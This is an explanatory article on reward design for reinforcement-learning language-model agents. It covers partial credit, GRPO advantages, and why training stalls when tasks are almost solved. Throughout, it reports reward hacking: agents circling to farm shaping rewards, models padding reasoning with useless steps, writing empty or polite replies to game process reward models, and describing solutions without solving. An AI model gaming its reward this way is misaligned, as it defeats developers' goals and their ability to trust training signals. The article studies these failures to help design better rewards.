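# Separate rewards for gathering evidence and for finishing a task, and why agents stall when a task is almost solved

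## Rewards for progress and rewards for finishing

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use this method to train language models for long jobs such as searching archives, repairing software or filling in web forms. Full success is often too rare to learn from, so many designers also reward progress, such as finding a relevant document or passing some of a program's tests. Agents trained this way sometimes become very good at the early stages of a task but no better, or even worse, at completing it.

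### An investigator and its rewards

A simple example is an agent that investigates accidents. It starts with a short brief and a list of record titles. It has fifteen turns, and on each one it either requests and reads a record or names a cause, which ends the case. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, built a very similar system from 731 real cases, including air and rail accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. Their agent has fifteen turns too, but it can also end a case by leaving it open and stating what is missing.

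An episode is one attempt at the task, from the brief to the final action or the step limit of fifteen turns. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given what it has read so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*), and training changes its parameters. The return is the total reward of an episode. Some methods discount later rewards, so that a correct answer on turn five counts for slightly more than the same answer on turn fourteen. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. Closure is the agent's decision that it has enough evidence and will commit to a conclusion.

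The simplest scheme gives the investigator a completion reward of 1 for naming the right cause and 0 for anything else, including reaching the step limit without an answer. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) define success this way in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, with a small discount for time, for agents that look for hidden answers in visual games.

An evidence reward pays for obtaining information that the final answer needs. Suppose five records in the file establish the cause, and the designer pays 0.1 for each of these key records the agent reads. That is one kind of partial credit, which covers any reward an unfinished or wrong attempt can earn for progress. When a designer adds reward to the task's own reward to make learning easier, the addition is a shaping reward. (One much-studied kind, potential-based shaping, pays for each rise in a progress score and charges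 for each fall.)

Designers had reasons to reward progress well before language-model agents existed. In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) wrote the reward for agents in simulated worlds as the sum of a success part, a progress part and a part unrelated to the goal, such as a small penalty per step. Two agents that had to move a piece of furniture to a target together succeeded 58% of the time with the progress part and 1% of the time without it.

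### Why rare success teaches so little

Most current training of language-model agents uses policy-gradient methods. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions from better-than-expected attempts more probable and actions from worse-than-expected attempts less probable. The expected score is called the baseline, and an attempt's advantage is its score minus the baseline. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), needs little computation to get the baseline. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the baseline is the average score of those attempts. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout, and the attempts together form a rollout group.

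Here is a group of four attempts at one case, scored first with the completion reward alone and then with the evidence reward added.

| Attempt | Key records read | Ending | Completion reward | Advantage | With evidence reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | names the right cause | 1 | +0.75 | 1.5 | +0.875 |
| B | 5 | reaches the step limit, names nothing | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
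| C | 4 | names a wrong cause | 0 | −0.25 | 0.4 | −0.225 |
| D | 1 | names a wrong cause | 0 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.525 |

Subtracting the average completion reward, 0.25, from each attempt's completion reward gives the first column of advantages. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the advantages without changing their signs or order. Attempt B was one action away from success but gets the same advantage as D, which had read almost nothing. Plain GRPO also applies an attempt's advantage to every action in it, so the update discourages B's five useful requests along with its failure to answer.

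If A is replaced with an attempt that read two key records and named a wrong cause, all four completion rewards are 0. The average and every advantage are then 0, so the group has no effect on the policy. This is the usual result on a hard task. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of eight has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, chance of containing at least one success. In the other 92% of groups, every attempt scores the same. Even an agent that takes each step correctly 90% of the time will complete a chain of 44 necessary steps in only about 1% of attempts.

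Larger groups are more likely to give a training signal, but they require more attempts per task. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, reports that with a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups of 16 and about 53% of groups of 64 give no signal. Getting that share below 5% takes 299 attempts per task. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that the extra attempts are worthwhile. A group a few times larger than usual can turn a task that mostly gives no signal into one that mostly does, with no change to the reward, whereas partial credit may reward progress in a wrong direction. But the same analysis also shows that the signal can be very uneven. If one attempt in a group of n succeeds, its advantage after division by the standard deviation is √(n−1), against −1/√(n−1) for each failure. For a group of eight, that is 2.65 against −0.38, so one lucky guess can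 dominate the update.

The evidence reward is another way to get a learning signal from the group where every attempt failed. The four attempts now score 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so their advantages are −0.1, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, and the update shifts the policy towards reading more of the records that matter. But attempt B has the highest advantage, and the update makes all of its actions more likely, including the requests it kept making after it had everything it needed.

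Bi and colleagues saw something similar in practice. They trained their investigator with groups of eight attempts, giving a reward of +1 when its decision to close a case or leave it open was right and −1 when it was wrong. Under that reward, the share of solvable cases it closed rose from 44.9% to 81.2%. When they added a judge model's marks for the quality of the written conclusion, and counted those marks on every attempt, the share fell to 17.4% within ten updates. They think the likely cause is that the marks still ranked the attempts in groups where every decision was wrong, and that this made the investigator less likely to close cases, but they did not test this separately.

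### The almost-solved plateau

Suppose the designer plots two curves during training. One shows progress, for instance the average share of key records the investigator reads, and the other shows the share of episodes that end with the right cause. In healthy training both rise. An almost-solved plateau is a period when progress is high or rising while the rate of finished tasks stays flat or falls. This is not an established term, and researchers have reported versions of the pattern under other names, including reward hacking and over-searching.

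In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a language model to edit film trailers by inspecting footage, calling editing tools and then delivering a result. In one run, a judge model also scored every turn, and that score counted towards the advantage with a fixed weight. After update 30 of 50, the reward for individual turns kept climbing while the score of the delivered work declined. At the end, 44.1% of this agent's attempts ran out of budget before they were done, against 0.3% for an agent trained on the final result alone, and it made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52. On the task of choosing which shots to use, it scored 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657. On the longest of the four editing tasks, however, it beat the agent trained on results alone, 0.239 to 0.201.

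Averages can also mislead, because progress may be rising on one set of tasks while completions stall on another. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of synthetic websites for training agents, avoids this problem by measuring the high-progress failure rate, which is the proportion of failures among attempts with a final progress score above 0.8.

The plateau takes three forms, and they need telling apart because the agent is doing something different in each.

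In one, the agent never takes the final action. The investigator reads all five key records and would keep making requests no matter how many turns it had. Sin and colleagues found a clear example in table-top games where the agent lifts cups or presses buttons to locate a hidden object. In one variant of their training, 63 of 300 test episodes ended with no answer, and in all 63 the agent had already seen enough to determine it. However, a missing answer doesn't by itself show that the agent was close to finishing. In two other games, the same variant left 186 of 200 episodes unanswered, and the agent had sufficient evidence in only one of those episodes. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients, also suggests that most unfinished tasks are not almost solved. Of its 1,053 incomplete runs, 146 had only actions left to take, 330 were missing only facts,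 documents or statuses, 358 had both kinds of work left, and 219 used up their 150 actions.

An agent can also stall by rechecking what it has already confirmed, so that it finishes late or, often, hits the step limit first. Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, saw this in a language model that had twenty turns to answer each question by chaining four facts together. It ran out of turns on 24.7% of questions, although it was right 64.6% of the time when it did answer. The model was following instructions, with no reinforcement learning involved, so reward for progress cannot be the only cause of this behavior. When a message at turn fourteen told the model to answer from the evidence it had, timeouts fell to 11.1%. Correct answers rose only from 49.1% to 53.1%, which suggests that many of the timed-out questions were further from solved than they looked.

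The agent may also take the final action and get it wrong. The investigator reads the five records, closes the case and blames the engine when the records point to the fuel. In the games of Sin and colleagues, between 66% and 92% of the answers given on sufficient evidence were correct, depending on the training method. Before each action, the agents listed the answers they still thought possible, and in most of the wrong cases the list had already excluded the true answer. The agent had therefore misread its evidence, and encouraging it to commit would not have fixed that. *ChainWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop-computer jobs, reports a related near miss in which agents produce relevant output that lacks details the automatic checker requires.

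Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by answering before they have enough evidence, and fixing one failure can cause the other. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools. In its ablations, rewarding tool use whether or not the verdict was correct led to over-searching, while rewarding only the verdict led to lazy searching.

Two different causes can produce the same pair of curves. One is that the reward may favour stopping short. If every request earns 0.1, whether or not the record matters, an investigator with ten turns left gives up a full point by closing now, which is as much as a correct answer earns. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, warns that a model rewarded for steps in isolation will "collect the step-points and never finish". In that case, more training will only strengthen the habit,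 because the model has already learned what the reward favours.

But training can also stall when finishing earns a higher reward. In the table above, a correct closure earns 1.5 and the best unfinished attempt earns 0.5, so the reward does not favour stopping. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified class of policies, that if a policy starts out more likely to produce outputs with mediocre reward than the best output, those mediocre outputs can become more likely and hold training near them for an arbitrarily long time. An investigator that reads records well but almost never names the right cause is in that position. Making a correct closure worth more than an unfinished attempt is therefore not always enough to prevent a stall.

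## When the reward makes stopping short the best choice

Whether a reward favours stopping short depends mainly on two quantities, the pay for one more request and the expected value of an answer.

### What an answer has to be worth

Take the investigator with fifteen turns again, and suppose the designer pays it e for every request, whatever the record contains. Answering ends the episode. If p is the chance that the answer is right, C the completion reward and L the penalty for a wrong answer, the expected value of answering is

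V = pC − (1 − p)L.

Suppose also that the investigator has read everything that matters, so p no longer changes, and that later rewards are not discounted. An answer on turn t comes after t − 1 rewarded requests, so the expected return is (t − 1)e + V. Each extra turn of waiting adds e, so the best turn to answer is the last one, turn fifteen, for an expected return of 14e + V. But the investigator could instead make a fifteenth request on that turn, for a total of 15e, so it does best to answer only if V is greater than e.

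Here are the expected returns with e = 0.1 and C = L = 1.

| Chance of being right | V | Answers on turn 6 | Answers on turn 15 | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The designer wanted the investigator to answer on turn six, right after the five key records, but that is the worst choice in every row. The investigator answers late at p = 0.7 and never answers at p = 0.5, with the switch at p = 0.55.

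In general, the investigator answers only if p is above (L + e)/(C + L). Without the reward for requests, the threshold would be 0.5 instead of 0.55. Under a fixed step limit, that reward therefore accounts for all of the delay but little of the refusal to answer, which comes mostly from the penalty, L. If L rises to 3, the threshold rises to 0.775, and an investigator that would be right 70% of the time doesn't answer. If L falls to 0, the investigator answers whenever p is above 0.1 and makes many bad guesses.

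An agent that waits until its last turn to answer uses fifteen turns where six would do, and it has to know exactly which turn is its last. If the limit is on time or on the amount of text, it may not know. Suppose there is a 5% chance after each turn that the episode ends before the next one. The expected value of a reward one turn away is then 95% of its full value, just as it would be with a discount factor, γ, of 0.95.

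With that discount and no step limit, an investigator that never answers earns e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ), which is 2.0 when e = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Making some requests and then answering earns a weighted average of 2.0 and V, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The investigator therefore answers at once if V is above 2.0 and never answers if V is below it. Since a correct answer earns only 1, even an investigator that is certain of the cause will keep making requests for as long as the episode lasts.

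The designer can fix this by raising C or lowering e, but either would have to change a lot. Even an investigator that is certain would answer only if C were above 2. With C back at 1 and p at 0.7, e would have to fall below 0.02, a fifth of its present size. If the designer restores the fifteen-turn limit and keeps the discount, the investigator again does best by waiting until the last turn to answer, for any V between 0.1 and 2.0.

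### Rewards the agent can collect again

All of this depends on the agent being able to earn e repeatedly. In an early example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), the agent learned to circle the goal and collect the shaping reward over and over. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that the agent keeps even after losing the progress that earned them.

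The AI company OpenAI later reported a similar result from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. The agent's boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, but the game did not directly reward progress around the course. In the terms above, e was large and C was close to zero.

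If each target had counted only once, the lagoon would have yielded points for only three hits. The same change works for the investigator. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.1 the first time the investigator reads each of the five key records, and nothing for any other request. After the fifth record, further requests earn nothing, so e in the inequality is 0. At p = 0.7, answering on turn six still earns 0.9, while never answering now earns 0.5 instead of 1.5. With no discount, the investigator loses nothing by waiting, but with any discount, it does best to answer immediately. It still has a reason to fetch the fifth record before answering, as the designer intended.

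However, this works only if few items carry a reward. If a file holds forty records and each earns a reward on its first reading, the fifteen turns run out before the rewards do, and the investigator behaves as it did before. Rewarding only the first reading also leaves the penalty unchanged, so an investigator with less than an even chance of being right still has a negative V and still does best not to answer.

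Mirchandani and colleagues used a once-only rule to prevent loops like the bicycle's. Their agents followed instructions in BabyAI, a simple grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a green key. One classifier detected when the agent had completed a simpler instruction, such as going to the red ball, and another judged whether that instruction was relevant to the task. Each relevant instruction earned a bonus at most once per episode, and the method also calls for a bonus small enough that no failed attempt can earn more than an optimal one. The agents learned faster than agents without bonuses on most of the six kinds of task. The bonuses neither helped nor hurt on one kind, where the simpler instructions were nearly as hard as the task itself. The researchers compared their method only with using no bonuses and with an older language-based scheme, so the results do not show how much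 the once-only rule contributed.

### When reasoning steps are the income

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in writing makes no requests, but designers can still reward it for partial progress. They train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of the reasoning. The usual method then adds up the scores. The total has no natural limit, since every extra step with a positive score raises it.

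*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained on mathematics with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. The model learned to write large numbers of short, useless steps. In one example, it worked through a number sequence in steps that scored above 0.9, then added steps containing only an emoji or a word such as "ready". Those steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but there were so many that the attempt's return reached 146.42. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5, less than the total for 34 such steps at 0.15 each.

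On MATH, a set of competition problems, the untrained model got 24.9% right. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the summed step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further in later passes. Gao and colleagues then limited the total in two ways. They subtracted a threshold from each score and set anything above zero to zero, so that good steps added nothing to the total and poor ones reduced it. They also used the difference between neighbouring scores as the reward, so most of the sum cancelled. With both changes, accuracy reached 31.4%. That is only 0.8 points higher than with rewards for correct answers alone, so for this model the changes mostly undid the damage from summing the scores.

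A model that pads keeps working after it has done everything useful, as the investigator did by making extra requests. Summing step rewards can also train a model to avoid the hard part of a problem. Pan and colleagues list this "reasoning without solving" among the common forms of reward hacking. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, explains that the model learns to produce safe intermediate steps, which raise the expected total without making the answer more likely to be right.

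Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Stop Summation*, which introduced a training method called PURE. They trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether individual reasoning steps were correct, then used its scores to train three language models on about 8,000 competition problems. When the reward was the sum of these scores, the models learned to describe how to solve a problem without solving it. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven steps with headings, describing which identities to apply and which terms to combine. The last step was to add the results to get the final value, but the model had not calculated any.

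An attempt from their training runs shows how the sum produces this. The problem was to rotate a complex number around a point. The model planned the work in the first three steps and tried to carry it out in the other six, making mistakes in steps 5, 7, 8 and 9. The credit in the table is the amount that pushes each step's probability up or down, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

| Step | What it does | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the softened minimum |
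|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plans | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | plans | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | plans | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | solves | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | solves, wrongly | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | solves | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | solves, wrongly | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | solves, wrongly | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | solves, wrongly | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

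Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. The planning steps get much more credit than the solving steps, which all get negative credit, including steps 4 and 6, which were correct. The update therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, although the attempt failed. If the model had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54, and each further planning step could have added as much as one more point.

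The model faces the same choice as the investigator, with planning steps in place of requests and the solution in place of the answer. The solution was worth −0.17 in this attempt, but six correct solving steps at 0.9 each would have been worth 5.4. Summing the step rewards therefore discourages solving only when the model makes enough mistakes, which is likely on the problems it most needs to practise.

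### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

PURE values an attempt by the score of its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score, and the steps after it get 0. In the example, the worst score is −0.70 at step 7, so the exact rule would give −0.70 to steps 1 to 7 and 0 to the last two. Good planning can no longer make up for a failed solution, and extra steps cannot raise the attempt's value.

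In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a softened version that needs no other change to the training code. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights adding up to 1, and then sums the results as usual. Low scores get most of the weight, and as T approaches 0 the sum approaches the minimum. The last column of the table uses T = 1, which spreads the reductions fairly widely, with the largest at step 5, the first mistake. The training runs used T = 0.1.

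Trained with the sum, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. These are the average accuracies from the best saved version of each model.

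| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only, by minimum | Step scores, plus correct answers on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of training on correct answers alone. But the 53.3% depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where that model scored 82.5% and the versions trained on either reward alone scored 60%. Without AMC23, its lead over training on correct answers falls from 5 points to less than 1. The gains for the other two models are more even across benchmarks, and each keeps a lead of about 3.5 points without AMC23.

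### How the minimum can reward stopping too

Rewarding an attempt by its lowest step score favors short attempts, because adding a step can lower that score but never raise it. If nothing else in the reward depends on finishing, a model does best by writing as little as possible, as long as what it writes scores well.

This eventually happened in the runs that used step scores alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward from step scores rose sharply at update 270 while the share of correct answers fell. Models that failed this way usually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the process reward model, which reads from left to right and scores each step with no information about whether more will follow. A polite remark contains no mathematical error, so it can score well even when it is the whole answer. They saw this collapse in every run without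 a reward for correct answers, and concluded that the minimum delays it but cannot prevent it.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tried the same method with their own process reward models, repeating each run with three random seeds. With a scorer trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates and the smaller mathematics model after several hundred. Both ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which the scorer rated at about 0.65.

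They also trained a scorer without human labels, using a language model's estimates of where each solution first goes wrong. The two mathematics models completed their 532 updates with this scorer without showing the problem. Qwen2.5-7B, however, came much closer to an almost-solved plateau. From about update 100, it would write one correct opening step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that 2n − 7 could be 3 or −3 but solved neither equation. The scorer gave this 0.99, and the step deserved a high score, but the reward had no term for the missing answer.

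Cheng and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the same mixture, it did not reliably delay the collapse. With the human-labelled scorer, every model still collapsed, and the smaller mathematics model did so sooner than without the mixture. The groups used different scorers, which may explain the different results. The size of the reward may also matter. If a correct answer earns 1 on a tenth of the problems, it adds only 0.1 per problem on average. When an empty response earns 0.65, an attempt that is always right needs an expected worst-step score above 0.55 to do better, and an attempt that is right half the time needs one above 0.60. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest changing the weights or checking more of the answers, but they tested neither.

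Another approach is to limit what a wrong attempt can earn from its correct steps. *Cliff* (2026) describes a method that can give each token (a word or part of a word) before the first mistake in a wrong attempt a fraction λ of the credit a token gets in a correct attempt. If the full credit is A and the baseline is b, each of these tokens earns λA − b, which plays the same role as e. A wrong attempt cannot gain by getting longer if λA − b is zero or less, so λ can be at most b/A. The baseline in these runs was only about 0.05, which would make λ very small, and the main experiments set λ to 0.

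*Cliff* also argues that the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Longer valid reasoning is a problem only if the extra text is padding, and the method should reward text that brings the model closer to a solution. The method therefore depends on the scorer being able to tell the two apart. This is easy for the investigator, because a program can check whether it has read a record before. It is much harder for written reasoning, where the scorer that Gao and colleagues used gave a positive score even to a step that consisted of the word "nothing".

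## When finishing pays more but training stalls before it

Even if the designer sets the rewards so that a correct closure earns more than anything else the investigator can do, training can stall before the investigator learns to close correctly. A policy-gradient update depends on how often the agent produces an outcome as well as on the outcome's reward, so training can favor a good outcome that is common over a better one that is rare.

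### A case with three outcomes

We can treat a whole attempt as a single choice with three possible outcomes. The investigator can fail outright and earn 0. It can read all five key records without naming the right cause, which counts as almost solved and earns 0.8. Or it can solve the case and earn 1. At the start of training, it fails outright 89% of the time, almost solves the case 10% of the time and solves it 1% of the time.

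The policy gives each outcome a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If one logit grows faster than another, its outcome becomes relatively more likely. Suppose also that the logits are independent, so that an update based on one outcome leaves the logits of the others alone. Shang and colleagues show that training then changes the logit of an outcome y at the rate

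π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the outcome's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward over all outcomes. The part in brackets is the advantage. Here V = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.09. The table gives this rate, or push, for each outcome, and then the push when the designer pays only the completion reward.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push | Push with completion reward only |
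|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.89 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.0801 | −0.0089 |
| Almost solved | 0.10 | 0.8 | +0.71 | +0.0710 | −0.0010 |
| Solved | 0.01 | 1 | +0.91 | +0.0091 | +0.0099 |

The "solved" outcome has a larger advantage than "almost solved", but the logit for "almost solved" rises nearly eight times as much because the investigator produces that outcome ten times as often. With the completion reward alone, "solved" is the only outcome whose logit rises.

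The order eventually reverses, but very late. When almost solved has a probability of 0.98 and the other two outcomes have 0.01 each, V is 0.794. Almost solved then has an advantage of only 0.006, but its push is 0.0059, still nearly three times the 0.0021 for solved. The few remaining failures keep the average below 0.8, so an almost-solved attempt is still better than average. All the pushes are also much smaller than before, so any further change is slow.

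If time is measured so that each logit changes by its current push in one unit, the average reward climbs from its starting value in the table, 0.09, to 0.75 in the first 25 units. The chance of solving a case rises to about 1.9% while failures become rarer, then falls to about 0.3% as almost solving it becomes the usual outcome. It takes roughly 2,000 units to reach 50%, compared with about 60 with only the completion reward. On a training chart, the run with partial credit would look like a quick success followed by a very long flat stretch.

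The size of the partial credit matters. If almost solving the task earned 0.12 instead of 0.8, training would at first push the agent about equally toward almost solving it and solving it. How often the agent already produces the outcome matters just as much. Shang and colleagues prove that changing the reward for an outcome that is very unlikely at the start barely affects training over a given period. Partial credit is therefore risky when it rewards something the agent can already do fairly often, such as reading records.

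### How long the delay can last

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay has no upper limit. They compare training on the true reward with training on an altered reward that scores an almost-solved output no higher than a failure. For any time T, if the solved output starts out rare enough, training on the true reward takes at least T longer to get close to the best possible score.

In the proof, almost solving the task starts out much more likely than solving it, so its logit grows faster and the probability of solving the task falls. That probability keeps falling at least until nearly every attempt almost solves the task. By then the logits barely change, because each logit's update is a probability times an advantage, and the only common outcome has an advantage close to zero. The rarer solving the task was at the start, the more completely the policy settles on almost solving it, and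 the longer it takes to leave. With the altered reward, almost solving the task always scores below average, so the policy moves directly towards solving it.

If the agent starts out solving the task with probability p, the proof shows that training takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13) with the true reward, and at most a constant times 1/p with the altered one. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but slowly. Making p 1,000 times smaller raises the ratio by a factor of only 1.7.

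The result also depends on strong simplifications. The policy is a linear softmax, where each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the output, whereas a language model learns its own features. Training uses exact gradients, so every outcome influences every update in proportion to its probability, even outcomes too rare for a real agent to ever sample. There is only one prompt, and each attempt is a single choice instead of a series of actions.

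The detailed version of the theorem also assumes that the policy starts close to the trap. If an almost-solved output earns 0.8, the starting probability of failures can be no more than 8%. If failures earn 0, as in the table, the starting probability of the solved output must also be below about 9 in a million. The example above is far from meeting these conditions, yet the same equation still produces a long delay, so they are sufficient for a stall but not necessary. In simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the almost-solved output a starting probability of 50% and the best output 5%, 10% or 15%. Training again concentrated on the almost-solved output first, and the delay was longer when the best output started out rarer. They saw similar delays when the policy learned from sampled outputs instead of exact gradients.

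Independence of the logits is probably the most doubtful assumption for real agents. In the general form of the equation, each output also pushes the logits of outputs that share features with it. Suppose "almost solved" and "solved" have an overlap of 0.5, where 1 means identical features and 0 means unrelated ones. The push on "solved" in the table then rises from 0.0091 to 0.0446, because much of what the investigator learns from an almost-solved attempt carries over. With an overlap of −0.5, the push falls to −0.0264, and every update makes solving less likely than it would otherwise be.

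Shang and colleagues prove that a negative overlap can lengthen the delay, or even prevent the policy from reaching the best output. With a positive overlap, the attraction does not necessarily get in the way, and when the two outputs are extremely similar, the policy may need partial credit to reach the better one. An investigating agent could plausibly have either kind of overlap. Learning which records matter should help it name the right cause. Learning to make another request whenever it could answer would make that harder, since it can only do one or the other each turn.

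Earlier research linked slow training to rewards that barely vary across a policy's outputs, but checking for low variance at the start would not help the designer here. In the example, the reward's variance starts at 0.066 with partial credit and 0.0099 with the completion reward only, so partial credit looks like the better training signal. The variance with partial credit then falls to 0.007 once the almost solved outcome reaches 98%. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, too, training stalls with the reward that has the higher initial variance.

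### Two instructions, one easier than the other

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models, using a task in which each response had to follow two instructions. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO for 1,000 updates. Each update used 96 attempts at each of 16 prompts. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction that a response followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

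One pair of instructions required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The untrained model was noticeably more likely to follow the verb rule, the easier of the two, than the alphabet rule. With partial credit, it learned the verb rule but not the alphabet rule. With only the completion reward, it learned both rules in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

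Another pair of instructions required the response to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The untrained model was about equally likely to follow either one, and both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns in two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, with different pairs of instructions.

The failed runs with the completion reward show a limit of the theorem, which uses exact gradients. A real model learns from a success only if it happens to produce one. Each update used 1,536 attempts, so if 1 in 10,000 responses follows both instructions, a success turns up about once every seven updates. Whether the model builds on those few successes can depend on luck. Shang and colleagues got different outcomes even with a fixed random seed, because computations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable.

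Once every response starts with a verb, all partial-credit scores are either 0.5 or 1. The two rewards are then equivalent, at least in a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, because scores of 0.5 and 1 give the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. If the theory explains the stall, partial credit must contribute to it before that point, by making responses that follow both instructions rarer than they would otherwise have been.

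Partial credit did better in other cases. The appendix reports two pairs of instructions in which Qwen3-1.7B again followed one far more often at first, yet learned both quickly with partial credit. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other asked for a response that started with a verb and counted from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. The completion reward taught the model both instructions in one pair but failed in the other. Such failures are especially common when the model starts with a near-zero chance of following both instructions.

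So a gap between the starting rates does not by itself predict a stall. Partial credit stalled in one pair that included the verb instruction but worked in another, which suggests that how two instructions interact also matters. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those with representative behaviour, so their results show that each pattern occurs, but not how often.

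If an agent never succeeds early in training, it can't learn from the completion reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, overcame this by giving partial credit first and switching to the completion reward later.

### When no attempt in the group succeeds

GRPO estimates the push on each outcome from small groups of attempts. If the investigator from the three-outcome example makes eight attempts at a case, it can produce these groups.

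| What the group contains | Share of groups | Effect with completion reward only | Effect with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures | 39.4% | none | none |
| Almost-solved attempts but no success | 52.9% | none | almost solved becomes more likely |
| At least one success | 7.7% | solved becomes more likely | solved becomes more likely, and usually almost solved too if the group contains it |

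The usual argument for partial credit is that some groups would otherwise have no effect on training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for instance, gives this reason for using it with coding agents. In this example, partial credit makes more than half of all groups useful for training. But the best attempt in each of these groups is still a failure that earns partial credit, and such groups are about seven times as common as groups with a success.

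When every attempt in a group fails, partial credit still ranks the attempts, and the update reinforces the highest-ranked one. This happened with attempt B in the investigator's group of four failed attempts. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a fundamental limitation of GRPO's baseline. Bi and colleagues suspected the same effect when their investigator largely stopped closing cases.

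Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the problem worse. In a group of one almost-solved attempt and seven failures, it raises the almost-solved attempt's advantage from 0.7 to 2.65, the same advantage a single success would get in its place. It would still be 2.65 if the partial credit were 0.12 or even 0.01, because the division removes the scale of the rewards. With exact gradients, the designer could weaken the attraction by reducing the partial credit. With the division, reducing it helps only in groups that also contain a success, which are rare.

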